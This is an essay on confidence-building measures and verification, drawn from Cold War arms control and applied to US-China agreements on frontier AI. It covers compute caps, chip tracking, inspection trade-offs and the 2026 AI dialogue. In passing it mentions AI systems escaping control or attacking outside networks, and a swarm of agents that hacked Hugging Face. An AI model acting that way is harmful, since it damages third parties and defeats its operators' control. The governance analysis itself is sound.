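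The best-known test was Kennedy's speech at American University on 10 June 1963, which Norman Cousins had urged him to give. Kennedy promised that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. According to Clinton St. Quarterly, Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers five days later. The Belfer Center adds that the two countries also made reciprocal cuts to defence budgets, troops in central Europe and the production of bomb material. The limited test ban followed within two months. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that Khrushchev praised the speech to Averell Harriman the day after the negotiators finished the treaty's text.

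The speech was probably less powerful than that sequence suggests. Khrushchev had already accepted the British and American proposal for talks in Moscow, as the Arms Control Association points out, and Kennedy used the speech to announce them. Clinton St. Quarterly stresses that the two sides agreed on the hotline within ten days of the speech. But Kennedy (1963), in *American University Commencement*, mentioned the hotline as an existing proposal, and Soviet negotiators had accepted the idea in April.

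The promise required little of Kennedy. Neither country had tested in the atmosphere since 1962, and he could resume if anyone else did. Eight days after the speech, American officials met to discuss test preparations, including atmospheric tests overseas, according to a State Department list of documents. A government planning to resume testing could have made the same promise. The speech may have been more informative than the promise, because a Cold War president who asked Americans to reconsider their attitude to the Soviet Union took a political risk at home.

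Khrushchev also had his own reasons to want a treaty after the Cuban missile crisis. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) argues that both superpowers wanted to make it harder for West Germany to build a nuclear bomb. These motives would have favoured a test ban even without any speech.

Kennedy also may not have been following Osgood. The Belfer Center believes that he knew the book, and Bidgood found it listed in Kennedy's papers, but one of the entries is for a copy that somebody in Michigan had sent in. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later said that he had not heard of GRIT until long afterwards and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. The thaw slowed that autumn, which the sociologist Amitai Etzioni blamed on West German objections and the approaching American election. Kennedy's initiative probably improved the atmosphere for a treaty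 that both leaders already had reasons to want.

Mikhail Gorbachev came closer to Osgood's rules in 1985, when he stopped Soviet nuclear tests and repeatedly extended the halt. It lasted 19 months, during which the United States carried out more than 20 tests. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026) gives two reasons why the Americans dismissed it. Ronald Reagan thought the Soviet Union had finished its tests, whereas the United States was still developing new weapons. Gorbachev had also announced the halt publicly a day after writing to Reagan, which made it look like propaganda. When George H. W. Bush announced cuts to American tactical nuclear weapons in 1991, he telephoned Gorbachev beforehand and sent someone to brief him. Gorbachev responded with his own cuts within a week.

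Bush's method worked better, but his audience was also much easier to persuade. Relations were good, both countries had completed their modernisation programmes, and the Soviet Union badly needed to save money. Even a step that gives up a lot can fail to persuade the other side. After Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, the United States destroyed its stocks and invited Soviet officials to visit the sites. The Soviet Union joined the treaty banning such weapons and then secretly expanded its own programme.

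### The hotline and the rules at sea

The hotline agreement of 20 June 1963 gave Washington and Moscow a round-the-clock telegraph circuit with a radio backup. During the Cuban missile crisis, some messages had taken many hours to arrive. The new line carried writing rather than speech, which gave leaders time to translate and think. Nothing obliged them to use it in an emergency, or to tell the truth when they did.

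The hotline between Washington and Moscow proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. After Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, the United States launched aircraft from a carrier to investigate. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow their purpose, so that Soviet commanders would not mistake the flight for an intervention in the war. Both governments wanted to avoid that misunderstanding, so the hotline was useful even though having one reveals almost nothing about a state's long-term intentions, since an aggressive state would also want one.

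At sea, American and Soviet crews had been harassing each other for years. In 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. The agreement on naval incidents that the two countries signed in May 1972 set rules for such encounters:

- Ships watching another navy had to keep far enough away to avoid a collision.
- Crews could not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at passing ships.
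- They could not shine searchlights at the bridge of another ship.
- Each government would generally give three to five days' notice of actions at sea that could endanger ships or aircraft.
- Naval officers would meet every year to review incidents.

The agreement did not limit the size of either fleet or specify a minimum distance between ships. Dangerous encounters became less common, though they did not stop. The rules were relatively easy to maintain because a captain could see a gun pointing at the ship and both navies could lose sailors in a collision. The annual meetings let officers deal with complaints quietly, and the meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had damaged most other contacts.

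### From Helsinki to Stockholm

A surprise attack in Europe could have begun as a military exercise, so 35 states promised in the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 to announce their largest manoeuvres. They strengthened the promise considerably in the Stockholm Document of 1986.

| Term | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal force | Voluntary | Politically binding |
| Exercises on land that required notice | More than 25,000 troops | At least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
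| Length of notice | 21 days | 42 days |
| Soviet territory covered | Within 250 km of its European borders | Everything west of the Urals |
| Foreign observers | At the host's discretion | Required from 17,000 troops |
| Inspection | None | On demand, with no right of refusal |

The Helsinki terms were easy to evade. In 1981, while the Polish government was struggling with the Solidarity movement, the Soviet Union held an exercise of about 100,000 troops near Poland and left the number out of its notice. Other governments could complain but had no right to inspect the exercise.

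Under the Stockholm terms, a state that suspected an unannounced exercise could demand an inspection, and the inspected state had to admit the inspectors within 36 hours. No state had to accept more than three inspections a year. States also exchanged annual calendars of their exercises and had to give about two years' warning of any that involved more than 75,000 troops, a rule that was closer to a limit than a confidence-building measure.

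The Soviet Union had rejected inspections on its territory for decades, but in August 1986 the chief of its general staff, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, came to Stockholm to announce that it would accept them. American inspectors visited an exercise near Minsk a year later. Accepting inspections was more informative than giving the Helsinki notices, because inspection would have been much more dangerous for a state preparing a surprise attack than for one that was not. The inspections also gave both sides practice before the INF Treaty introduced far more intrusive ones. However, Gorbachev's wider change of policy made the concession possible, so the measure did not create the trust that produced it.

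### Why the Vienna Document did not stop a war

The Vienna Document, first adopted in 1990 and revised several times since, continued the Stockholm system with lower thresholds. By 2011 it required states to give notice of exercises with at least 9,000 troops and to invite observers to those with at least 13,000. In 2017 Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops for a joint exercise that many Western governments thought was far larger.

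A more serious weakness was that governments did not have to give advance notice of exercises they called without warning to their own troops, since the purpose was to test readiness. Russia ordered one such exercise with about 150,000 troops in February 2014, as its forces were seizing Crimea.

In February 2022, Ukraine used a procedure in the Vienna Document to ask Russia to explain the troops massing near its borders. Russia had 48 hours to reply but did not answer, and it stayed away from the meeting Ukraine then requested. It invaded on 24 February.

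By then satellites had shown the build-up and the American government had publicly predicted an invasion. Better notice would not have prevented the war, because Russia was not acting out of a mistaken fear about an exercise. Its refusal to explain the deployment was still informative, since a government with an innocent reason would have lost little by giving it. The Vienna Document could produce a warning, but the threatened state and its allies had to decide what to do about it.

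### Scientists who tested the methods first

Joint technical work is a form of observation in which both sides test a method of measurement. It can remove the objection that nobody could check an agreement, though it shows little about whether a government will honour one. The National Security Archive describes how American, British and Soviet experts met in Geneva in 1958 to study ways of detecting nuclear tests, including air samples, sound waves and seismic signals. They agreed on the outline of a monitoring network, but within months new American data suggested that small underground explosions would be harder to identify. Soviet negotiators suspected a manoeuvre. The two sides had agreed on the science quickly and had no shared procedure for revising it.

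**The private monitoring stations of 1986.** The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American campaign group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismometers near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. American seismologists began recording there in July 1986, during Gorbachev's halt to testing. They learned how well the local rock carried seismic waves, which helped to estimate how small an explosion distant instruments could detect. The Soviet government had long treated inspectors as spies, so letting Americans in was a notable step. But when it resumed tests in 1987, it had the stations switched off during its explosions, so they could not measure what mattered most to military planners.

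The 1988 joint verification experiment went further. A 1974 treaty had limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it and suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. In 1985 Reagan invited Soviet experts to measure a test in Nevada, but Soviet media dismissed the offer as a distraction. Three years later each country let the other measure one of its explosions, in Nevada in August and in Kazakhstan in September. The Americans favoured measuring the explosion with a cable buried close to the bomb. Instruments recorded the speed of the shock wave as it crushed the cable, which showed how powerful the explosion was. Both sides could compare the result with distant seismic readings.

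The comparison mattered because rock in Kazakhstan carries seismic waves better than rock in Nevada. A Soviet test therefore looked larger from far away than an American one of equal power, and some earlier American accusations had probably rested on overestimates of Soviet tests. The two governments agreed on new verification terms in 1990 and ratified the treaty that year. Bidgood and Revill think Gorbachev's testing halt helped revive the subject, although Reagan never reciprocated it.

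**The seismic experts' group.** In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a group of scientists to design a worldwide system for sharing seismic data. The group tested data exchange with 37 countries in 1984, ran a more ambitious trial in 1991, and began a continuous one in 1995. Formal negotiations on a complete test ban started only in 1994, so diplomats had a working prototype for the seismic part of the network they wrote into the treaty. The scientists could do this work before there was a treaty because they left open whether to ban tests. The treaty has not entered into force, but the network the group helped create has detected every North Korean nuclear test.

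### What AI versions would reveal and cost

Each kind of measure has a plausible counterpart for frontier AI. The table lists shared tests separately because their main purpose is to improve methods.

| Kind | AI counterpart | What it would reveal | What it would cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Communication | Incident notice: a channel for reporting that an AI system has escaped control or is attacking outside networks | That the harm was an accident, if the recipient believes it | Embarrassment, and clues to the system's weaknesses |
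| Notice | Advance notice of training runs above a compute threshold | When a run will start and roughly how large it is | A rival might hurry to match it |
| Observation | Observed evaluations: foreign experts watch a lab test a model for a dangerous ability | How capable that model is and how carefully the lab tests it | Exposure of the lab's progress and perhaps its methods |
| Joint technical work | Shared tests: experts from both countries run the same tests on a publicly available model | Whether the tests give consistent results | Staff time, and some knowledge of how to find dangerous abilities |
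| Self-restraint | An announced wait before using a new model for AI research | Willingness to give up time, if others can confirm it | Part of any lead |

**Incident notice** is probably the easiest measure to agree on, because both sides want to avoid mistaking an accident for an attack. The US-China dialogue on AI would be an obvious place to arrange it. But a government that had launched a cyberattack on purpose could use the same channel to call it an accident. A government reporting a real accident could make its report more believable by sending technical records that let the recipient stop the system, since a deliberate attacker would not want to share them. Hostile acts were easier to attribute under the naval agreement, because a captain could see whose gun was pointing at the ship, while the source of an AI attack may be hard to trace.

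**Notice of training runs** would have some of the same weaknesses as notice of military exercises. A developer could split a run into parts below the threshold or describe it as routine. Without a way to check, it would be hard to tell honest notices from incomplete ones, as it was under the Helsinki terms. Notice would still help a government plan, and a large unannounced run would at least justify asking about it.

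An observed evaluation would reveal more about capability, but the host could show a weaker model than its best one or use the visit to advertise its strength. The visit would reveal much about intentions only if it covered something that a lab planning to evade an agreement would want to hide, such as unreleased models. An honest lab would also be most reluctant to show these to a competitor. Kydd's condition suggests starting with a test that exposes enough to inconvenience a cheat without giving away an honest lab's lead, although nobody knows whether such a test exists for AI.

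**Shared tests** could start without that difficulty. Experts could check whether two teams get the same result on the same public model and publish the reasons for any difference. Later, they could adapt the 1988 experiment by having a host run a training job of known size while visitors estimate the amount of computation from outside. As with the seismic network, experts could find out whether a method works before governments decide whether to accept a limit.

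**Self-restraint** depends heavily on timing. A lab that announces a pause just after finishing a large training run gives up little, and its rivals will suspect that it chose the moment for that reason, as Reagan suspected of Gorbachev. A pause would be better evidence if it began when the lab had chips ready and a model to train, and if outsiders could see that the chips were idle.

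## Verification: the obstacle that mediation and drafting do not remove

To show a rival that its chips are idle, a lab has to let inspectors or instruments near a data centre that may also hold trade secrets and military work, so even a government that intended to keep an agreement might refuse access. A mediator can suggest a different kind of visit, and a drafter can describe it clearly, but neither can stop inspectors from learning from what they see.

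### Why openness can be dangerous

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2019) start from a puzzle like Fearon's about war. Arming is expensive, so rivals should often be able to agree on something cheaper. People usually say rivals fail to agree because they fear secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman think this is incomplete, because a state could dispel the fear by letting the other side inspect whatever it liked. They argue that states refuse because inspectors would learn too much. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may also show how to attack the base.

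A deal therefore needs monitoring that is good enough to deter the inspected state from cheating, but limited enough that the inspecting state would rather keep the deal than exploit what it has learned.

All the numbers in this example are invented. State B accepts a limit on AI training, and state A monitors it. Keeping the deal is worth 50 points to each. Cheating is worth 80 points to B if A fails to notice and 20 if A notices. A can also break the deal by using what its inspectors have learned to sabotage B's data centres or copy B's methods. That is worth 30 points to A, plus a bonus that grows as inspections become more thorough. The bonus is twice as large if B's sites hold many other secrets.

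| Chance that A detects cheating | B's average from cheating | A's payoff from breaking the deal: few other secrets | A's payoff from breaking the deal: many other secrets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 68 | 36 | 42 |
| 40% | 56 | 42 | 54 |
| 60% | 44 | 48 | 66 |
| 80% | 32 | 54 | 78 |

Any figure above 50 gives that state a reason to break the deal. If the sites hold few other secrets, a detection chance between 50% and about 67% keeps B from cheating and A from exploiting the inspections. If they hold many, no level does both, because B cheats below 50% and A exploits the inspections above about 33%.

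If A's satellites alone gave it a 60% chance of detecting cheating, the states would need no inspectors and B would expose nothing new. But if undetected cheating would give B a decisive lead, worth 170 points instead of 80, A would need at least an 80% chance of detection, and the deal would fail even at sites with few other secrets.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, B decides in each period whether to arm secretly. The deal can deter it from doing so if

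δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

where k is the cost of trying to arm, λ is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and τ is the chance that A detects an attempt that has not succeeded. W is what B could expect from a conflict once armed, V is what it would get if A punished it, S is the most that A can offer B for complying, and δ is the weight on the next period. The left side is B's expected loss from cheating. B loses S if it succeeds, because A then sees the new weapons, or if it fails and A catches it. The right side is B's expected gain. More openness raises τ, which helps, but it may also raise what A could get from a conflict.

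Without that side effect, Coe and Vaynman find that a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat. If monitoring were perfect, A would discover cheating at once and could respond just as it would have without a deal. That may be too optimistic for AI, since a long halt might scatter the researchers A would need to catch up. Still, the result suggests that a large gain from cheating prevents a deal mainly when inspections also expose something valuable.

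Coe and Vaynman draw evidence from three very different periods. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The security office that had hidden the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to conceal a weapons programme. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated inspection teams, so thorough inspections would have helped his enemies find him. Many American officials took his resistance as a sign that he had banned weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

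Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, since a battleship took years to build and spies could easily see it. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspectors. Britain objected to inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material were, and France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

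In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and place to check a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised it could not accept such inspections itself. The INF Treaty of 1987 provided for more limited inspections. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years, while Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. The United States had devised a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing the details of other missiles.

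Governments may also exaggerate the danger of inspections. Soviet leaders eventually decided that their military was resisting inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect Soviet power. So the trade-off depends partly on what leaders believe, which can change without new technology.

### Technologies that inspectors cannot easily separate

In 2023 Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, asked which technologies make this trade-off worst. They looked at how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, and at how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to look closely. If the technology is everywhere, looking closely reveals a great deal about other things. They examined 24 weapons technologies, including these:

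| | Few uses | Many uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Military and civilian uses look different** | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: the superpowers agreed on limits that satellites could check | Warships: naval powers agreed on limits that spies could check |
| **They look alike** | Nuclear fuel production: states accepted intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, recent drones and satellites since about 1970: talks on limits failed or never produced an agreement |

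As satellites improved, space weapons became harder to distinguish from civilian spacecraft. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections, because American officials were confident that they could identify such weapons themselves. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle. The United States refused, and it did not want inspectors near its satellites. Talks failed three times between 1978 and 1989.

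Vaynman and Volpe group AI with satellites and expect attempts to limit military AI to fail. They recommend agreements on what states do with AI rather than what they possess, although they admit that a victim could then respond only after the damage was done.

Their pessimism is persuasive for a ban on military AI, but less so for a compute cap. A cap applies to every large training run, so inspectors do not need to know whether a model is for civilian or military use. Coe and Vaynman note that states in the 1930s could similarly, in theory, have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, to stop each other from building mechanised armies. That would have been easy to check but extremely costly. A compute cap has a milder version of this drawback because it also restricts civilian progress. Inspectors would still have to distinguish training a model from running one, which can involve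 the same chips.

The assumption that AI is everywhere is also only partly true, because few of the many organisations that use AI can train a frontier model. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that such training needs huge, visible sites and chips from a very concentrated supply chain. Many steps of that chain have only one to three companies, whereas each type of controlled nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He concedes that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would weaken his argument. Even a few sites may hold many secrets, because one data centre may contain a lab's best model as well as its customers' data.

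Another premise is that cheating on an AI agreement could bring an advantage so quickly that monitoring would have to be nearly perfect. Frontier models take months to train, which gives inspectors some time. But a lab that found a much more efficient training method would need fewer chips and less time, and inspectors might not know the method existed.

The pessimistic case also assumes that inspectors have to see a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) or its code. They might not need to if somebody can build an AI equivalent of the sensor at the missile factory.

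### How to check a limit on computation

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks, and no single method does both well. Inspectors must check that declared chips are doing what their owners claim, and that nobody has enough undeclared chips to break the rules elsewhere.

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss | Readiness |
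| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satellite images and energy data | Where large data centres are and roughly how much power they use | What the chips are doing; small or disguised sites | Usable now, but only as a supplement |
| Chip records | How many chips a factory made and who received them | Smuggled chips and false entries | Can start with declarations and inspections |
| On-site inspection | How many chips are present and, with cameras, whether any leave | What the chips are doing, unless inspectors get more access | Can start as soon as governments allow it |
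| Power sensors and network taps | Whether electricity use and data traffic fit the declared work | Work that a developer has disguised | Still needs research and testing |
| Security features inside chips | Detailed records of what each chip ran | Tampering by a manufacturer or a powerful state | Some are in use, but not secure enough for this purpose |
| Cryptographic proofs | That a stated program gave a stated result on secret data | Models and chips that the owner left out | Techniques exist, but rivals have no tested system |
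| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects that instruments miss | Anything a small, loyal group keeps quiet | Can start soon; effectiveness uncertain |

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres. Chips could also report their own location by answering coded questions from several servers, and the delay in each reply would limit how far away the chip could be. For example, a reply that reaches a server 10 milliseconds after it sends the question must come from within 1,500 kilometres, because signals cannot travel faster than light. The chip proves its identity with a secret key, so a state that extracted the key could have another device answer for the chip from a different location.

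Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can try to account for how they are used. As an invented example, suppose a site has 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The site has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. A training run of 10^24 FLOP, the level above which Scher and colleagues would prohibit training, needs about 700,000 chip-hours. If inspectors account for 90% of the site's chip-hours, the remaining 10% is just enough for a prohibited run every month. If they account for 98%, a prohibited run would take nearly five months. With a cap of 10^26 FLOP, even the whole site would need more than nine months to reach the cap, so cheating would be much easier to notice, but the cap would allow far more powerful models. Negotiators would have to weigh the safety of a lower cap against the greater accuracy needed to verify it.

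To test a developer's records, inspectors could repeat randomly chosen pieces of the declared work and compare the results. If 10% of the pieces were fake, repeating 20 of them would have an 88% chance of exposing at least one. However, a developer might design code and data specially to pass such checks, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. The inspectors would also need a computer that both sides trusted with the secrets in the developer's code and data.

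A cheater could also spread training across several sites. Scher and Thiergart therefore think inspectors may have to watch sites with as few as several thousand chips. One remedy would be to restrict the connections between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could exchange data quickly with each other but have only a slow link to the outside, which could send text to users but would be too slow for efficient training with other groups. Inspectors would need physical access to install and monitor the links, but they would not have to see any code.

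They could also attach a separate processor to each chip to compare the chip's memory with the declared work. A sealed enclosure would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

People have often exposed violations that instruments missed. Defectors revealed the secret Soviet biological weapons programme, and Iraq's concealed weapons work was exposed after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law fled. But both programmes had already run for years, and a government that expects whistleblowers can restrict a project to fewer people. A ban on certain kinds of AI research would probably depend even more on informants, because some experiments need few chips.

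Recent surveys are fairly hopeful about checking compliance with rules for large data centres. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that such checks could be possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort, even on pessimistic assumptions. Scher and Thiergart think many agreements would be verifiable sooner if governments allowed physical inspections in place of missing technology. They also warn that most of the methods they studied need years of development. Baker and colleagues expect that states will be able to evade the chip-based methods and attached devices until researchers make substantial progress.

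The methods that governments could use soonest are therefore mostly those that expose more information or prove less about compliance. Inspectors can already visit a data centre if its owner agrees, but a device that reveals only whether the owner is complying still needs work. This is a good reason to develop such devices before negotiations begin, as the seismic experts did for the nuclear test ban. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes a system that engineers could quickly add to existing data centres.

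The newest survey, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), has both American and Chinese authors. It groups the options into oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and discusses how to turn broad goals into claims that somebody can check. It describes the methods as varying in maturity and calls for more testing, with governments and industry involved. Agreement between American and Chinese researchers on a research agenda is encouraging, but it does not commit either government to admitting an inspector.

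### Who has inspected whom

States have often signed arms control agreements without any means of checking compliance. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues at Uppsala University sorted 128 treaties from 1817 to 2021 by their oversight. Some treaties give an independent body the right to check compliance. Under others, states report on themselves or can only raise concerns with each other. The largest group, nearly 40% of the treaties, has no oversight at all. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

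Wan and colleagues call the lack of oversight a political choice and think that verification requires mutual trust at a time when both sides feel vulnerable. Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests instead that the interwar naval treaties had no inspections because spies could already see enough, and that good monitoring is most useful when trust is missing. So the 40% probably includes both agreements that needed no inspectors and agreements that nobody could enforce.

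Andersson Sundén and colleagues used a different set of Uppsala data, covering 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases. In treaties with more members, inspectors came from an international institution about 47% of the time. These inspectors used remote monitoring, such as cameras and electronic seals, eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

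They infer that an AI treaty with many members should rely on continuous remote monitoring, with visits to investigate anything unusual. The figures don't prove that institutions are better at remote monitoring, because they may have had more suitable things to watch, such as reactors, which stay in one place for decades, rather than mobile missiles. But data centres also stay in one place, so the suggestion is reasonable.

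The researchers see three places where the comparison between AI and older weapons fails:

- **Dual use.** Inspectors looking for sarin ask whether a substance is present. The same AI chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors may have to judge whether a capability is dangerous.
- **Staff.** Nuclear and chemical inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier labs may earn $500,000 to $3 million.
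- **Speed.** Chemical inspectors still largely use procedures from 1997, but AI changes substantially every 6 to 24 months.

A compute cap would reduce the first problem, since inspectors can measure computation without judging what a model might do. But it would make the third worse, because the right threshold would keep changing.

### What a third party could add

Coe and Vaynman think that an outside inspector could in principle remove the trade-off by seeing everything necessary and reporting only whether a state had complied. Unlike the go-between in Fey and Ramsay's theorem, this inspector would have its own evidence. But each side would have to believe that the inspector was impartial and that the other side's spies had not infiltrated it, which would be hard after the CIA's use of inspections in Iraq.

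*Local detours on a narrow path* notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects civil nuclear sites in China, a modest precedent for inspecting AI labs there. But China has openly possessed nuclear weapons since 1964, so those inspections reveal much less about its power than inspections of its leading AI labs would.

**A trusted laboratory** could rerun samples of the computing work each side had declared, using computers that both sides had examined and helped to guard. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computers "a tall order". The laboratory would also be an obvious target for theft, since it would receive valuable code and data from both rivals. Keeping it small and erasing each sample after the test would limit the damage from a theft.

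**Jointly built equipment** would address a different suspicion, that a sensor's maker had hidden something inside it. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, consider verification methods among the best subjects for joint research by rivals. Experts from both countries could agree on a design, and each side could then pick finished devices at random and take them apart. A neutral manufacturer might help, but neither side would have to rely on its honesty alone.

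Cryptography could let inspectors report a result without learning the secrets behind it. According to Lawfare, one party can run an agreed program on private data and give the other only the answer, such as whether a training run exceeded the cap, with proof that the program ran correctly. Dong, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes a similar case in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, so the idea has support on both sides. But a valid proof about one model does not show that a lab has no other model, so somebody still has to count the chips.

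Drafters can make verification easier by choosing claims that a test can settle, such as "this site did not train a model above the threshold" rather than "this lab develops AI responsibly." Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* also recommends narrow claims that can be checked without anyone handing over weights or data, though Amodo develops verification hardware and so has an interest in what the paper recommends.

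Even a trusted inspector could not punish a violation. The International Atomic Energy Agency reports suspected violations to the UN Security Council, which decides what to do (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). The United States and China can each veto the Council's decisions. If one cheated on an AI agreement, the other's main remedy would be to resume its own development, so the inspector would have to warn that country early enough for it to catch up.

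## Applying the techniques to the United States and China

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in May 2024. They have since agreed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, and that the two governments should discuss AI regularly and warn each other about incidents. Neither has accepted a limit on the capability of its models.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

At the 2024 meeting in Geneva, American officials complained about Chinese misuse of AI and Chinese officials complained about American restrictions on technology. They issued no joint statement. That November, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the commitment. Neither had to give up much, since neither wanted to hand that decision to a machine, and the commitment included no way to check compliance.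 The two governments held no second round of the Geneva talks before Biden left office.

*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed an official dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it. On 20 September, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. China's commerce ministry described this as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). Diplomats and security officials had led the Geneva talks, but economic officials now led the dialogue. That makes it easier to trade a concession on AI for one on tariffs, and easier for a trade dispute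 to interrupt the talks.

Xi visited Washington later that week. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", and said both leaders had agreed to use the new term. The Chinese list of results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), does not use that term and instead includes a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents".

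The difference is probably harmless for now, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. But a later American government could return to researchers' narrower meaning and argue that the channel did not cover an ordinary model that went wrong.

The next exchange was due in November. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements a week later still did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

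Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The two governments then gave different accounts of what they had agreed on AI:

- Bessent said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. In the same interview, quoted by AsiaOne, he applied this first to "any military decisions" and then only to "major" operations. A drone that picks its own target might break the first version but not the second.
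- The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has Xi urging both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. It mentions neither a military agreement nor the incident channel.
- BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails". That phrase is also missing from the Chinese account.

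Neither government seems to have announced a separate session of the dialogue or a working channel. On 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), a commentary for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, still described the dialogue as scheduled for that month. Officials may have met quietly, but the only public result of the November exchange is a principle about military AI. Only one side has described it, in two versions, whereas in 2024 both governments published the same commitment.

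### What counts as an incident?

A near-miss in the spring of 2026 shows why the channel could be useful. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) retells a CNN report that an American military analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was taking parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst noticed the mistake. CNN published the story two days before the New York talks, but neither government has linked the story to the talks. The leaders had already discussed a dialogue in May.

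It is unclear whether the channel would cover such a case. No AI system escaped control, and the American government might not want to tell China about a boarding it had cancelled. According to Huxiu, the main dispute is over who decides whether an incident seriously threatens national security. China wants the same definition to bind both sides.

The Chinese government seems to want detailed rules. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, cites a person involved in the negotiations to describe China's aims for the November AI dialogue. The two sides would first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents a government must report, how quickly, what information it must share and what happens if it fails to report. China also wanted more countries to have a voice.

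A drafter could make progress by giving both governments the same list of cases before writing a definition. The list might include the cargo ship, the swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and a stolen model that turns up on a foreign server. If the governments disagreed about any of these, they would at least find out before an emergency.

### Is either side ready for limits?

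Both governments acknowledge some danger. Bessent has spoken of shared risks and of preventing "a misunderstanding between our two systems". Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, said in October that the two countries should guard against risks and discuss rules that could apply worldwide (Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026)). But ripeness would require each side to think the race itself too harmful to continue, which goes beyond fearing accidents.

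**The American position** is that leading the race makes the country safer. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent says American labs' lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, supports dialogue but rejects any "globalist scheme of control". A government that thinks this way would see a limit on its own labs as a threat to its security.

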